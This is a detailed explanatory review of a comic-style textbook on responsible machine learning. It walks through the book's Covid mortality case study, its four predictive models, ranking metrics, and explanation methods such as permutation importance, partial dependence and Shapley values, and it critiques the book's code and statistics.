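# "The Hitchhiker's Guide to Responsible Machine Learning" by Biecek, Kozak and Zawada

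## What the book is and where it came from

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Responsible Machine Learning*, by Przemysław Biecek, Anna Kozak and Aleksander Zawada (2022), is a short illustrated book that teaches beginners to build a predictive model and then examine what it has learned. A predictive model is a function that takes data about a case and returns a prediction. In machine learning, a computer usually builds this function from past examples. Because nobody writes the function by hand, the people who use the model may not know what its predictions depend on. The book's single worked example is a model that ranks people by their risk of dying after a Covid infection.

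The first edition has 52 pages. In *Backstage*, his account of the book's origins, Biecek estimates that it takes two hours to read. Two pages of comic alternate with two pages of text. Each text section starts with the intuition behind a method, then gives R code that readers can run and change. Biecek refers readers to *Explanatory Model Analysis*, his 2021 textbook with Tomasz Burzykowski, for the mathematics. The statistician Di Cook, whose endorsement appears in *About this book*, flipped through the comics first and compared the text and margin figures to a sandwich filling.

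Biecek leads MI2.AI, a Warsaw research group that works on explainable AI, the methods that show how a model's output depends on its inputs. He also wrote DALEX, the software the book relies on, and makes comics in his spare time, according to his profile at the Swedish research network ELLIIT. Kozak belongs to the same group, and her posts on R-bloggers include a series of DALEX tutorials that began in October 2020. Zawada drew the illustrations and the cover. All three are credited as authors, and Biecek signed the preface.

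### Beta, Bit and the robot

Biecek invented the characters Beta and Bit for earlier books on data literacy, most of which exist only in Polish. On the Beta and Bit series website, he describes Beta as a "math geek" who wants every analysis to have a solid foundation. Bit is a computer scientist who codes robots, breaks security measures and "usually acts first then thinks".

*Ingredients for Responsible Machine Learning* (Marmolejo-Ramos, Ospina and colleagues, 2022), a review of the book, retells the plot. Beta and Bit have to model the risk of death after infection and suggest the order, by age, in which people should get the vaccine. Nobody gives them data, so they start by reading about the disease. Later they find a suitable data set, explore it and try one model after another. Bit wants quick results, while Beta keeps asking for another check or another model to compare. The third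 character is DALEX, a robot that the reviewers liken to a friendly Dalek, one of the armoured villains of the television series *Doctor Who*. DALEX demands explanations of the models at key points, and the reader gradually realises that the robot is the software package of the same name. The story ends with the release of an app in which anyone can look up their own risk.

Biecek chose the comic format because it can show decisions. Analysts constantly have to choose whether to try a different model, explore the current one in another way or look for other data, and a textbook that presents only the finished analysis leaves those choices out. In the comic, two characters with different temperaments argue about them.

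### From the epidemic to the comic

The case comes from the group's own work. In the first half of 2020 Biecek's team joined MOCOS (MOdelling COronavirus Spread), an international team that Tyll Kruger, a professor in Wrocław, had founded to project the course of the epidemic and advise the authorities. According to Warsaw University of Technology's *Scientists analyze the development of the COVID-19 pandemic*, Biecek's group studied the risk factors for severe illness and death among people with a confirmed infection. The result was a calculator at crs19.pl that estimates a visitor's risk from their age, gender and existing illnesses, such as diabetes, cancer or heart disease.

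More people used the model than its makers expected. Epidemiological services wanted it, as did people worried about their own chances, and major media in Poland and Germany reported on it. *Step 10. Model Deployment*, the last chapter of the 2023 edition, says that tens of thousands of people had used it after two months. R-bloggers' *Rashomon effect and the severe condition after Covid-19 infections* describes a second version, for which the team tested hundreds of models on 52,580 Polish cases recorded up to November 2020. The book's data stop in August 2020 and it builds only four models, so the calculator and the book's code will probably give different numbers for the same person.

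Biecek had another reason to think the case worth teaching. In *Responsible Prediction Making of COVID-19 Mortality (Student Abstract)*, Baniecki and Biecek (2021) reviewed the published models for diagnosing Covid or predicting its course and found that most did not follow the principles of responsible AI, which they took to include fairness, explainability and accountability.

*The Experience Economy*, a business book by Joseph Pine and James Gilmore that Biecek had been reading, partly inspired the choice of a comic. He admired how Hans Rosling told stories with statistics, but he also wanted the audience to take part in the story, as players do in a role-playing game. The code allows this, since a reader who doubts one of Bit's decisions can change a line and see what would have happened.

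### The data

The real records came from epidemiological interviews. According to *Step 0. Hello model!*, the opening chapter of the 2023 edition, they covered all patients the Polish sanitary inspectorate reached between March and August 2020, and the team obtained them in collaboration with the National Institute of Public Health. Instead of these records, readers download artificial data that the team generated to preserve the relationships found in the real data.

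Using simulated data protects the patients and still lets anyone repeat every calculation, but it means that the book's results describe a simulated population. The book's page on the Beta and Bit site promises findings "rooted in actual, tangible information". That is true only indirectly, and readers can't check which details of the real data the simulation lost. The real records included only people with symptoms and a positive test, so they missed many infected young adults. In April 2020 the virus also spread faster among coal miners, many of them young men, and the authors suspect that this affected the death rate.

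The data come in two files. The training data, from which the computer builds a model, cover infections from spring 2020. In the R edition, this file holds 10,000 people, of whom 513 died. A flexible model can fit its training data so closely that it also learns chance patterns, which statisticians call overfitting. The validation data are separate cases from summer 2020 that play no part in building the model, so good performance on them suggests that the model has learned patterns that hold beyond the training data.

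Many projects have only one data set, so they hold back part of it, perhaps a fifth, for testing. Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues point out that the book sets the higher standard of testing on a new data set. This matters in an epidemic because a random fifth of the spring cases would share every peculiarity of that spring, including the miners.

The model returns a risk score. Biecek, Kozak and Zawada want to use it to sort people by risk, rather than to guess who will live and who will die, so that those at the top of the list can get a vaccine early or a pulse oximeter (a device that measures oxygen in the blood) to use at home. Only the order of the scores matters for this sorting. The book's first model gives a 25-year-old a score of 0.00045, or 45 deaths per 100,000 infections.

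### What "responsible" means here

*Explanation is a process* (Biecek, 2023), a tutorial Biecek taught from the same material in August 2023, gives the clearest definition of responsible machine learning. It compares two lists of steps, headed "IrResponsible" and "Responsible" machine learning. Both start with selecting a problem and optimising the model's predictive performance on the test set. The irresponsible modeller then jumps to another problem without testing anything else. The responsible modeller verifies that the model has not accidentally learned artifacts in the data and that it agrees with what specialists already know about the subject, then monitors it "because the future is usually different from the training data". In the miners' case, for example, a model might learn a pattern from one outbreak in one industry and apply it to young men in general.

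Taken literally, the step about the test set is bad advice, because a test set used to design a model no longer provides an independent evaluation of it. Biecek is more careful in his code, where he uses the spring data to find the best settings and keeps the summer data for the comparison afterwards.

The book's idea of responsibility is narrower than the word suggests. In the 2022 preface, Biecek mentions fairness, bias and ethics as concerns of society, and the consequences of releasing a model as a concern of regulators, but he organises the book around algorithms, software and process, with no entry for fairness. In his author's note on Leanpub's page for *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Responsible Machine Learning*, he compares machine learning to atomic energy and counts discrimination among the things that can kill a project. In an interview with Maciej Chojnowski, he says responsibility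 for a model lies with the human who created it. The book teaches that person to test the model. In *But what is it all about?*, the preface to the second edition, Biecek (2023) answers data scientists who ask how to build models responsibly with "test, test and test them all over again".

### Explaining in order to question

Biecek dislikes both usual names for the methods used for this testing. "Interpretable machine learning" is wrong, he argues in *Backstage*, because not every model is interpretable and interpretation is not the goal. "Explainable AI" draws the discussion towards psychology, as if a model had to explain itself the way a teacher explains things to students. He usually wants a justification of the prediction, so that people can question it. If a high score turns out to rest mostly on diabetes, a doctor can ask whether diabetes is really that dangerous. He therefore prefers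 "Explanatory Model Analysis", which would help statisticians understand a model much as exploratory data analysis, their first look at a new data set, helps them understand data.

Biecek has since taken the argument a good deal further. In 2021 he still wanted justifications as a means of questioning a model, but the title of a later conference paper, *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify* (Biecek and Samek, 2024), presents the two as opposites. The paper divides the field into two cultures. BLUE explanations are for people who use a model or live with its decisions, such as patients and bank customers. They have to be simple and are usually meant to build trust. RED explanations are for people who build and audit models. They can be as complicated as necessary if they are faithful to the model and help someone find a fault or learn something about the data. The colours come from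 computer security, where a blue team defends a system and a red team attacks it to find weak points. Biecek and Samek think researchers have neglected the RED side.

The paper's main illustration is again a model of the risk of dying from Covid, this time a hypothetical one used to decide who gets the vaccine first. A patient or doctor needs to know whether to trust the model. A developer wants to know where it fails and what can be learned from it about a disease that was new at the time. The comic mostly trains developers. Confusingly, the paper puts "responsible models" on the BLUE side, but checking for artifacts and for agreement with domain knowledge, which the comic calls responsible, is RED work.

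The strongest opposition comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. Biecek and Samek reply that her criticism concerns explanations that hide a model's faults from its users. They argue that developers should examine every kind of model, because even a simple-looking one becomes hard to analyse with as few as ten parameters, and a readable model can still be wrong. This is a good reason to test simple models too, but a weaker reason to choose a complex model where a simple one would do as well.

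Other researchers have taken up the division. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) uses it to sort audiences, with two shades of blue for different degrees of expertise, and *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) bases a scheme for governing AI on it. The name "Explanatory Model Analysis" has caught on less. Biecek himself writes of "eXplainable Artificial Intelligence" in the 2023 preface, and the 2024 paper uses the abbreviation XAI throughout.

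### Editions and steps

MI2DataLab announced the book in July 2021, in a blog post also titled *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Responsible Machine Learning*, as a cross between a textbook and a comic due that autumn. The English version went online before the end of the year. Schweitzer Online lists the printed R edition as published on 13 February 2022. The 2023 edition has code in both Python and R and is free to read online. Biecek and Samek cite it with Hubert Baniecki, a colleague from the same group, as a fourth author.

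The 2023 edition numbers its steps from 0 to 10:

| Step | Subject | What the reader does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hello model! | States the problem and turns a US table of death rates into a first model |
| 1 | Data exploration | Plots the data and removes unsuitable variables |
| 2 | Model performance | Measures how well a model ranks people |
| 3 | Grow a tree | Trains a decision tree, a branching series of questions |
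| 4 | Plant a forest | Trains a random forest, which combines many trees |
| 5 | Hyperparameter optimisation | Searches for better settings for the forest |
| 6 | Variable importance | Finds out which variables each model relies on |
| 7 | Partial dependence and accumulated local effects | Traces how predictions change with one variable across the whole data set |
| 8 | Shapley values and break-down plots | Divides one person's prediction among the variables |
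| 9 | Ceteris paribus | Changes one fact about a person and recalculates the prediction |
| 10 | Model deployment | Puts models and explanations on an interactive web page |

In *Backstage*, from 2021, Biecek describes four iterations, each with a more complex and more effective model. In the 2023 preface, he writes that the book covers one complete iteration. Both editions have the same four models, but he uses "iteration" differently. In 2021 each new model counted as an iteration, while by 2023 the word meant the whole process of reading the data, training several candidate models and analysing what each had learned.

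The later count fits the book better. The models do not improve at every step, since in the Python version the tree does worse on the summer data than the handwritten model before it. Although Biecek says that each step yields knowledge for the next model, the book introduces explanation methods only in step 6, after the fourth and last model is finished.

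## Building and comparing the four models

### Step 0: a model without data

Biecek, Kozak and Zawada want a ranking, so they choose a measure of ranking quality before building any models. They take their first model from a table on the website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, so it needs no patient records. The table compares the Covid death rate in each age group with the rate among children aged 5 to 17.

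The rate was 15 times the children's rate for people aged 18 to 29, 400 times for those aged 50 to 64, and 7,900 times for those aged 85 or over. The table does not give the children's risk, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Responsible Machine Learning* uses a figure of 0.003%, or 0.00003, from Polish data from the start of the pandemic. A 25-year-old's score is therefore 15 × 0.00003 = 0.00045. The code in *Step 0. Hello model!* first gives everyone the ratio for the oldest group, then overwrites it for people under 84.5, under 74.5 and so on, until each person has the ratio for their age. Steve, the 25-year-old in the example, has diabetes, but his score would be the same without it because the CDC model uses only age.

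The base risk of 0.00003 doesn't affect the ranking, since doubling it would double every score and leave everyone in the same order. But it does matter when scores are compared with a cutoff. The book later counts scores of at least 0.1 as predicted deaths, and doubling the base risk would move everyone aged 75 to 84 above that cutoff, from 0.084 to 0.168.

The reader then wraps the model in an explainer, an object that stores the model, a function for getting its predictions, the test data and the true outcomes. R packages return predictions in different forms, and the explainer converts them to one form, so the same commands work on a handwritten function and on a forest of several hundred trees. The reader still has to know the original form, because in the R code the risk of death is in the second column of the tree's output but in the first column of the forest's. Anyone who reused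 the tree's line for the forest would get probabilities of survival and rank people in reverse order of risk.

### Step 1: choosing the data

The 9,487 survivors in the spring data were 44 years old on average, and the 513 people who died were 74. According to the summary table in MI2's *Step 1. Data Exploration (EDA)*, 53% of those who died had cardiovascular disease, compared with 9% of survivors. Diabetes was rarer, but 23% of the people who had it died (78 of 338), compared with 4.5% of everyone else.

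MI2 treats the sample as representative because it is large, but even a large sample is biased if it leaves out infections without symptoms. The missing cases include young survivors, so the data exaggerate the risk for a young person who catches the virus. The ranking of the age groups is probably still right, because the differences between them are so large. The coal miners are a separate problem because the data have no column for occupation, so every model in the book predicts the same risk for a miner as for anyone else of the same age, gender and health.

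Before training anything, Biecek, Kozak and Zawada apply the rule "Do not condition on future", which means that a model may use only what people will know when they need the prediction. They therefore remove hospitalisation, fever and cough. Of those who died, 94% had been in hospital, against 25% of survivors, so a model that used hospitalisation would score very well in tests. But nobody could use it to plan vaccinations, because nobody knows in advance who will end up in hospital. The remaining variables are age, gender, cardiovascular disease, neurological disease, kidney disease, diabetes and cancer.

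Whether a column holds information from the future depends on how people will use the model. For vaccination, the prediction has to come before the infection, so it is right to drop all three columns. But "The Hitchhiker's Guide to Responsible Machine Learning" also suggests giving pulse oximeters to people at high risk. A doctor who gives one to a patient with a positive test already knows whether the patient has a fever, and could reasonably use that in the prediction. Vaccination decisions also depend on the chance of infection, which the models can't estimate because everyone in the data had caught the virus. The models estimate only the risk of dying once infected.

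### Step 2: measuring a ranking

MI2's *Step 2. Model Performance* introduces the usual measures with a different example, in which morning sickness serves as a pregnancy test. Of 100 pregnant women, 39 have morning sickness (true positives) and 61 do not (false negatives). Of 1,000 women who are not pregnant, 150 have it (false positives) and 850 do not (true negatives). Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of pregnant women the test finds, 39%. Precision is the share of positive results that are correct, 39 out of 189, or 20.6%. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The R edition prints it as 33.8%, but the formula gives 27.0%.

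Accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, is 889 out of 1,100, or 81%. A test that gave every woman a negative result would be 91% accurate. Accuracy is misleading in the same way for the Covid models, where the outcome of interest is much rarer.

All these measures are calculated from yes-or-no predictions, but the Covid models return scores, so they need a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.1, the CDC model flags only people aged 85 or over. Only one set of counts fits the rates that MI2 prints for it: 233 of the 10,000 summer cases died, and the model flagged 196 people, 51 of whom died. Recall is 21.9% (51 of 233) and precision is 26.0% (51 of 196). The precision is also a check on the base risk, since the model gives this age group a risk of 23.7%, close to the 26.0% who died.

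A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate, the share of survivors wrongly flagged, at every possible cutoff. The CDC model has only nine different scores, so ten cutoffs cover all the possibilities. At a cutoff of 0.1, recall is 21.9% and the false positive rate is 1.5% (145 of 9,767 survivors). The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.907.

The AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of one person who died and one who survived, in which the person who died had the higher score. The 233 deaths and 9,767 survivors give about 2.28 million pairs. DALEX's *R/model_performance.R* counts a tie as half. Perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1 and random ranking gives 0.5. If the CDC model only separated people aged 85 and over from everyone else, its AUC would be 0.602, so most of its performance comes from ranking the younger age groups.

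The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot show whether a model overstates everyone's risk. A model trained on the spring data could do this in summer, because the death rate fell from 5.1% in the spring data to 2.3% in the summer data. The AUC is therefore adequate for a model that decides who comes first in a queue, but not for one that tells website visitors their personal risk.

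Chance also limits the comparison, because with only 233 deaths, another summer sample of the same size could give a noticeably different AUC. The Hanley–McNeil formula, a common approximation, gives a standard error (the typical size of this variation) of about 0.013 for an AUC near 0.91 and 0.010 for one near 0.945.

### Step 3: growing a tree

The second model, a decision tree, is the first that a computer builds from the data. The computer starts with all 10,000 spring cases in one group, called the root, and looks for the question that best separates those who died from those who survived. MI2's *Step 3. Grow a tree* measures how mixed a group is by its Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each outcome. It equals the chance that two people picked at random from the group, with replacement, had different outcomes. At the root, 5.13% died and 94.87% survived,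 so the impurity is 1 − 0.0513² − 0.9487² = 0.0973.

The algorithm tries every variable and every cutoff. For each split, it averages the impurity of the two new groups, weighted by size. The counts in the spring summary table are enough to do this by hand for the illnesses. Splitting by diabetes gives a group of 338 people with an impurity of 0.355 and a group of 9,662 with an impurity of 0.086, for a weighted average of 0.0951. Splitting by cardiovascular disease gives 0.0879, which is better because it is lower.

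Splitting on diabetes improves the weighted average even though the diabetic group is far more mixed than the root, because the other group is much larger. MI2 also finds that 70 is the best of the age cutoffs 30, 50 and 70, although it produces the most mixed younger group and the most mixed older group of the three. When the computer can try every age, it first splits at 67. It then repeats the search within each new group until a stopping rule applies. Without such a rule, the tree would overfit the spring data.

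In R, the tree has an AUC of 0.914 on the summer data and beats the CDC model, but according to the Python text, the tree does worse than that model. Biecek repeats the Python result in his 2023 tutorial. The trees are built differently. The Python tree splits by Gini impurity and allows at most three splits in a row. The R tree uses a chi-squared test, which measures how unlikely a difference between groups would be by chance, and stops when no split has a p-value below 0.0001. MI2 also warns that R and Python calculate the AUC differently by default.

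A workshop that MI2 (2022) based on the book helps to explain why the results are so close, since the tree and the CDC model each do better on one kind of comparison. The workshop used the same R settings for the tree, and its output shows that the tree gave at least 7,000 of the 10,000 summer cases the same score, 0.0078. These cases include a woman of 57 and men of 34 and 29, all without any of the listed illnesses. The CDC model distinguishes between these three people, giving them scores of 0.012, 0.00135 and 0.00045. The tree is better at recognising illness. It gives a 48-year-old woman with cardiovascular disease a score of 0.040, while the CDC model gives her only 0.0039.

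Because so many scores are equal, the way ties are handled can change the AUC. The R tree's AUC is 0.9126 in the workshop and 0.9136 in the book, although recall and precision are identical to the last digit. A likely reason is that the DALEX developers rewrote the AUC function in version 2.3.0 to handle repeated predictions. A difference of 0.001 is too small to reverse the order by itself, but the tree's lead in R is only 0.007, about half a standard error, so a slightly different tree could easily fall behind.

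MI2 adds that the R tree also beats the CDC model on the training data. To check this, readers have to correct the R edition's code for switching an explainer to the spring data. The code compares the whole table with "Yes" instead of only the Death column.

### Step 4: planting a forest

A shallow decision tree misses real patterns, while a deep one changes a lot when the training data change slightly. The random forest, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, averages the predictions of many deep trees, so their individual mistakes partly cancel out.

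Averaging helps only if the trees differ, and MI2's *Step 4. Plant a forest* describes two ways to make them differ. First, each tree is trained on its own bootstrap sample, made by drawing cases at random from the training data and putting each one back before the next draw. In 10,000 draws from 10,000 people, some appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. Second, the algorithm considers only a random subset of the variables at each split. In the workshop's forest of 500 trees, it chose from two of the seven variables each time. This prevents age, the strongest variable, from dominating every tree in the same way.

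The people left out of a tree's bootstrap sample can be used to test that tree, because it wasn't trained on them. On the summer data, the random forest built in R has an AUC of 0.943.

The forest improves on the tree by 0.029. Because both models were tested on the same people, the standard error of that difference is smaller than the roughly 0.017 it would be with separate groups, so the forest is probably better.

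### Step 5: tuning the forest

A forest's hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the number of trees and their maximum depth. MI2's *Step 5. Hyperparameter Optimisation* looks for better values by random search, in which the computer tests ten randomly chosen combinations. The R version tries between 50 and 500 trees and depths from 1 to 10, and also varies two other settings.

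To keep the summer data out of this search, Biecek, Kozak and Zawada use 5-fold cross-validation within the spring data. They split the data into five parts, train a forest on four, measure its AUC on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. Ten combinations of settings therefore require 50 forests. A final forest is then trained on all the spring data with the best settings, which are 264 trees with a maximum depth of 9 in R and 242 trees with a maximum depth of 6 in Python.

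The tuned random forest in R has the highest AUC of the four models, 0.945. MI2 tuned it despite having warned that random forests don't respond much to tuning.

### Comparing the results

The book prints recall, precision and accuracy next to each AUC, but comparing the four models on these measures is misleading. Recall falls from 86% for the tree to under 3% for the tuned forest because the two use different cutoffs. The R code sets the cutoff to 0.1 for the CDC model and the tree but sets none for the two forests, so they use DALEX's default, which the documentation page *Dataset Level Model Performance Measures* gives as 0.5. Very few people have a predicted risk of death that high. Even a 76-year-old man with cardiovascular disease has a predicted risk of only 0.33 in the workshop's forest.

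The workshop also tested its untuned forest at a cutoff of 0.1. The table below adds that result and one for a rule that always predicts survival. The counts follow from the printed rates.

| Model (R, summer data) | Cutoff | People flagged | Deaths among them, of 233 | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC model | 0.1 | 196 | 51 | 96.73% | 0.907 |
| Tree | 0.1 | 1,347 | 201 | 88.22% | 0.914 |
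| Forest | 0.5 | 23 | 10 | 97.64% | 0.943 |
| Tuned forest | 0.5 | 15 | 6 | 97.64% | 0.945 |
| Workshop forest | 0.1 | 1,367 | 210 | 88.20% | 0.944 |
| "Nobody dies" | – | 0 | 0 | 97.67% | 0.5 |

Accuracy is no better as a guide. A rule that predicts nobody dies would protect no one, yet it makes 233 errors, while each of the book's forests makes 236. The rule is therefore more accurate than even the best model in the book.

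Comparing the tree with the workshop forest is fairer, because they share a cutoff and flag almost the same number of people. The forest finds nine more of the 233 deaths and flags 20 more people. The improvement is modest in practice, and readers might expect a larger one from the difference in AUC.

The gain from tuning is much harder to defend. It is 0.002, a fifth of the standard error of a single AUC. This comparison somewhat understates the evidence for the gain, because both forests rank the same people. An unusual summer sample would push both AUCs in the same direction, so much of the chance variation would cancel out. But the gain would reach two standard errors of the difference only if the correlation between the two AUC estimates were about 0.995.

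The workshop's results give a simpler reason to doubt the gain from tuning. Its untuned forest scored 0.9445, and the book's tuned forest scored 0.9447. The two untuned forests therefore differ by almost as much as the book's forest gained from tuning.

The tuned forest ranked the summer cases better than the spring ones. Its AUC in cross-validation on the spring data was 0.927, which is 0.017 lower than on the summer data. That difference is about eight times the gain from tuning. Models usually do worse on new data, so the people infected in summer were apparently easier to rank. The summer result is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the model would do equally well in another season.

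The workshop also included a model that the book leaves out, a logistic regression. This older statistical method adds up a contribution from each variable and converts the total into a probability. The workshop's version allows the effect of age to follow a curve, but the fitted curve is almost straight. The model has eight coefficients and a constant, and its AUC on the summer data is 0.941. At a cutoff of 0.1, it flags 1,065 people, including 197 of those who died. The tree catches only four more deaths but flags 282 more people. Following Cynthia Rudin's advice to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions would therefore have lowered the AUC here by only about 0.003 compared with the tuned forest.

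## Questioning the models and releasing one

After step 5 the reader knows how well each of the four models ranks people, but not what the models have learned. According to *Step 6. Variable-importance*, a computer can easily train and tune models, but examining them takes knowledge of the subject. Readers can understand the CDC model and the tree by looking at their rules. A forest of several hundred trees is too large for that, so the remaining methods change a model's inputs and record how its predictions change.

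Biecek, Kozak and Zawada arrange these methods in an "XAI pyramid". The top level shows the whole model, and each lower level adds detail, down to a single prediction. They intend the pyramid as a common language for comparing models, because models that predict equally well can still describe the disease differently.

### Step 6: which variables matter

Permutation importance measures how much a model's performance depends on each variable. The reader shuffles one column of the summer data, such as age, so that people get each other's ages. This keeps the overall distribution of ages but removes the link between age and death. The importance of age is the model's loss on the shuffled data minus its loss on the original data, so the reader doesn't have to retrain the model. The loss here is 1 − AUC, so the importance equals the fall in AUC.

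Shuffling age raises the untuned forest's loss by 0.158, lowering its AUC from about 0.943 to 0.785. Cardiovascular disease comes next with 0.021, and no other variable reaches 0.01. Age is also the most important variable in the other three models. The CDC model uses only age, so shuffling any other variable doesn't change its loss. The tree depends on cancer and cardiovascular disease as well as age.

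A variable with a low score can still be informative, because the variables overlap. When the reader shuffles one, the others partly make up for it. The seven scores add up to 0.201, but shuffling all the variables together raises the loss by 0.420. Even with the ages shuffled, the forest ranks 78.5% of pairs correctly. *Step 6* suggests shuffling all the illnesses as a group, which would better show what they contribute together.

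The smaller scores are also too noisy to rank. DALEX saves time by calculating importance on random samples of the data, so the scores change from run to run. In the forest from the 2022 workshop, cardiovascular disease scored 0.015 on one run and 0.019 on the next. Diabetes comes third in the book's forest but scored only 0.002 in the workshop's, behind cancer, gender and kidney disease.

In *One Permutation Is All You Need*, Dorador (2025) regards this randomness as a problem for auditors, who need results they can reproduce. Averaging over more shuffles reduces the variation but never removes it. Dorador instead sorts the values of a variable and moves each by half the length of the list, which produces a single fixed shuffle. In nearly 200 test scenarios, this method improved accuracy in difficult conditions such as small samples and noisy data.

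The fixed shuffle works better for age than for the illnesses. Almost everyone has a "no" for kidney disease, so who receives a "yes" depends on how the software orders ties, perhaps by position in the file. The score is then repeatable but partly arbitrary, and it would still change with a different sample of patients.

Dorador also distinguishes three questions about importance: how much a variable matters in reality, how well a type of model could do without it, and how much one finished model uses it. Permutation importance addresses only the last. Dorador argues that ignoring the correlations between variables is correct for that purpose, although critics have called it a flaw. The CDC model supports this, since cardiovascular disease should score zero in a model that never uses it, however common the disease is among old people. The argument is weaker for a forest, because shuffling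 creates cases such as a 20-year-old with the illnesses of an 80-year-old, and the forest had few or no such cases in its training data.

### Step 7: how predictions change with age

Once readers know that age matters, they will want to see how. A partial dependence curve shows the average prediction at each age. To find its value at age 70, the reader sets everyone's age to 70, leaves the rest of their records alone and averages the model's predictions:

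PD(t) = (1/n) × Σ f(t, other variables of person j)

Here f is the model, t is the chosen age, and the sum runs over all n people in the data.

For the CDC model, the curve is the model itself, so readers can work it out from the code in *Step 0. Hello model!* The risk is 0.012 from age 50 to 64, 0.033 from 65 to 74, 0.084 from 75 to 84 and 0.237 from 85. In the models trained on the spring data, Biecek finds the steep rise at around 65 instead. The tree's curve then goes flat because the tree is too shallow to separate the oldest patients from other elderly patients.

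The R-bloggers article on the crs19.pl model advises building many different models and comparing their curves. Here risk rises with age in all four models, so that finding doesn't depend on one algorithm. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because three of the models were trained on the same 10,000 people and share any bias in that sample. Only the CDC model provides independent evidence, and its steep rise begins at a different age. To draw the comparison in R, readers have to correct the code in *Step 7. Partial Dependence and Accumulated Local Effects*, which passes three of the explainers to the plot command instead of their curves.

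Partial dependence has the same problem with correlated variables as shuffling. Setting everyone's age to 90 produces a group of 90-year-olds with the health of the average patient. At the spring rate, only 11% of them would have cardiovascular disease. The curve therefore probably understates the average risk the forest would predict for real 90-year-olds.

Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid most of these unrealistic cases by changing each person's age only slightly. The reader divides the ages into narrow intervals. For each person between 60 and 65, for example, the model predicts the risk at 65 and at 60, and the reader averages the differences. Adding up these average differences from the youngest interval to the oldest gives the curve.

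*Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles*, a chapter of the textbook *Explanatory Model Analysis*, gives an example where partial dependence fails completely. The model is f = (x₁ + 1) × x₂, and the two variables are always equal and spread evenly between −1 and 1. At x₁ = z, partial dependence is (z + 1) times the average of x₂, which is 0, so the curve is flat and x₁ seems to have no effect. But raising x₁ lowers the prediction when x₂ is negative and raises it when x₂ is positive. The ALE curve, (z² − 1)/2 plus a constant, shows this effect, falling by half a unit until z = 0 and then rising by the same amount.

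An ALE curve is an average, so it can hide differences between people. *Step 7* therefore recommends drawing separate curves for groups, such as people with and without diabetes, or having the software cluster people whose individual curves look alike. If a model only adds up the effects of its variables, all the individual curves are parallel. Curves with different shapes reveal an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on another. The step's title mentions ALE, but the book draws only partial dependence curves. In R, adding `type = "accumulated"` to the command produces the ALE curve.

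### Step 8: dividing up one prediction

In the steps about single predictions, Steve changes from a 25-year-old to a 76-year-old man with cardiovascular disease and none of the other listed illnesses. The tuned forest in Python gives him a risk of 0.344, about four times the CDC model's 0.084. A doctor would want to know which facts about Steve account for the forest's figure.

A break-down plot starts from the average prediction for everyone in the data. Setting everyone's age to Steve's, 76, changes that average, and the change is the contribution of age. The next step keeps that age and gives everyone cardiovascular disease, and so on through all seven variables. By the end every record is identical to Steve's, so the final average is his prediction, 0.344. The contributions therefore add up exactly to the difference between his prediction and the original average.

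However, the contributions can depend on the order of the changes. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (Gosiewska and Biecek, 2019) demonstrates this with a random forest that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. The model gives a two-year-old boy in second class a 96.4% chance of survival. The table shows the contributions to this prediction, in percentage points, for two orders, and the Shapley values, which average the contributions over all orders.

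| Order of changes | Being male | Second class | Being two years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, class, age | −19 | −6.6 | +81.2 |
| Sex, age, class | −19 | +48 | +26.6 |
| Average over all orders (Shapley value) | −9 | +24 | +41 |

Most second-class passengers were adults, and most children travelled in third class. A second-class ticket slightly lowers a man's predicted chance of survival but greatly raises a child's. Both sets of contributions are correct, but a reader who saw only one would get the wrong idea about second class.

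The break-down method uses one order, starting with the variables that have the largest effects. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a reward among players who earned it together. Biecek introduces them with an election in which two parties have 49% of the seats each and a third has 2%. Any two parties can form a government. If the parties join one at a time, the second to arrive always completes the majority. Each party arrives second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third, including the party with 2% of the seats.

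For a prediction, the variables take the place of the parties. The Shapley value of variable j is

φⱼ = (1/p!) × Σ (average prediction after fixing j − average prediction just before)

where p is the number of variables and the sum covers all p! orders. The values add up to the whole difference to be explained, two variables with identical effects get equal shares, and a variable that never changes a prediction gets nothing. The remaining property is that the values for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate values.

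Seven variables have 5,040 possible orders. DALEX draws 25 of them at random by default, according to *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, another chapter of the textbook. This shortcut is unnecessary for the Covid models because there are only 128 different sets of variables to fix. Calculating one average for each set would give the exact Shapley values, while working through 25 orders separately can require 152 averages.

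Averaging contributions over different orders removes their dependence on order but hides the interaction that caused it. A contribution of +24 points for second class describes neither the effect on a man nor the effect on a child. Gosiewska and Biecek would rather report age and class as one joint contribution of +53.5 points, and they found such interactions to be frequent in their benchmark. They also suggest plotting how much each contribution varies between orders. This is a useful warning about order, but a forest trained on another sample of patients might also give Steve quite different contributions, which the plot would not show.

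The same thing happens with real Covid patients. In *Contrasting factors associated with COVID-19-related ICU admission and death outcomes*, Cavallaro, Moiz and colleagues (2021) calculated Shapley values for hospital patients. Chronic heart disease and hypertension raised the predicted risk of death for some patients and lowered it for others. A single importance score for the whole data set would hide this difference.

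Correlation also causes disagreement over what it means to fix a variable. The book overwrites the variable's value for everyone in the data. For example, everyone is given cardiovascular disease but keeps their own age. In *BASIC XAI with DALEX*, Kozak describes the method to beginners as selecting only the records that already have the chosen value and averaging their predictions. The two procedures can give different results even for the CDC model. Overwriting an illness changes none of the model's predictions, so the illness contributes nothing. Selecting people with cardiovascular disease produces an older group with a higher average score, so an effect of age is attributed to the illness.

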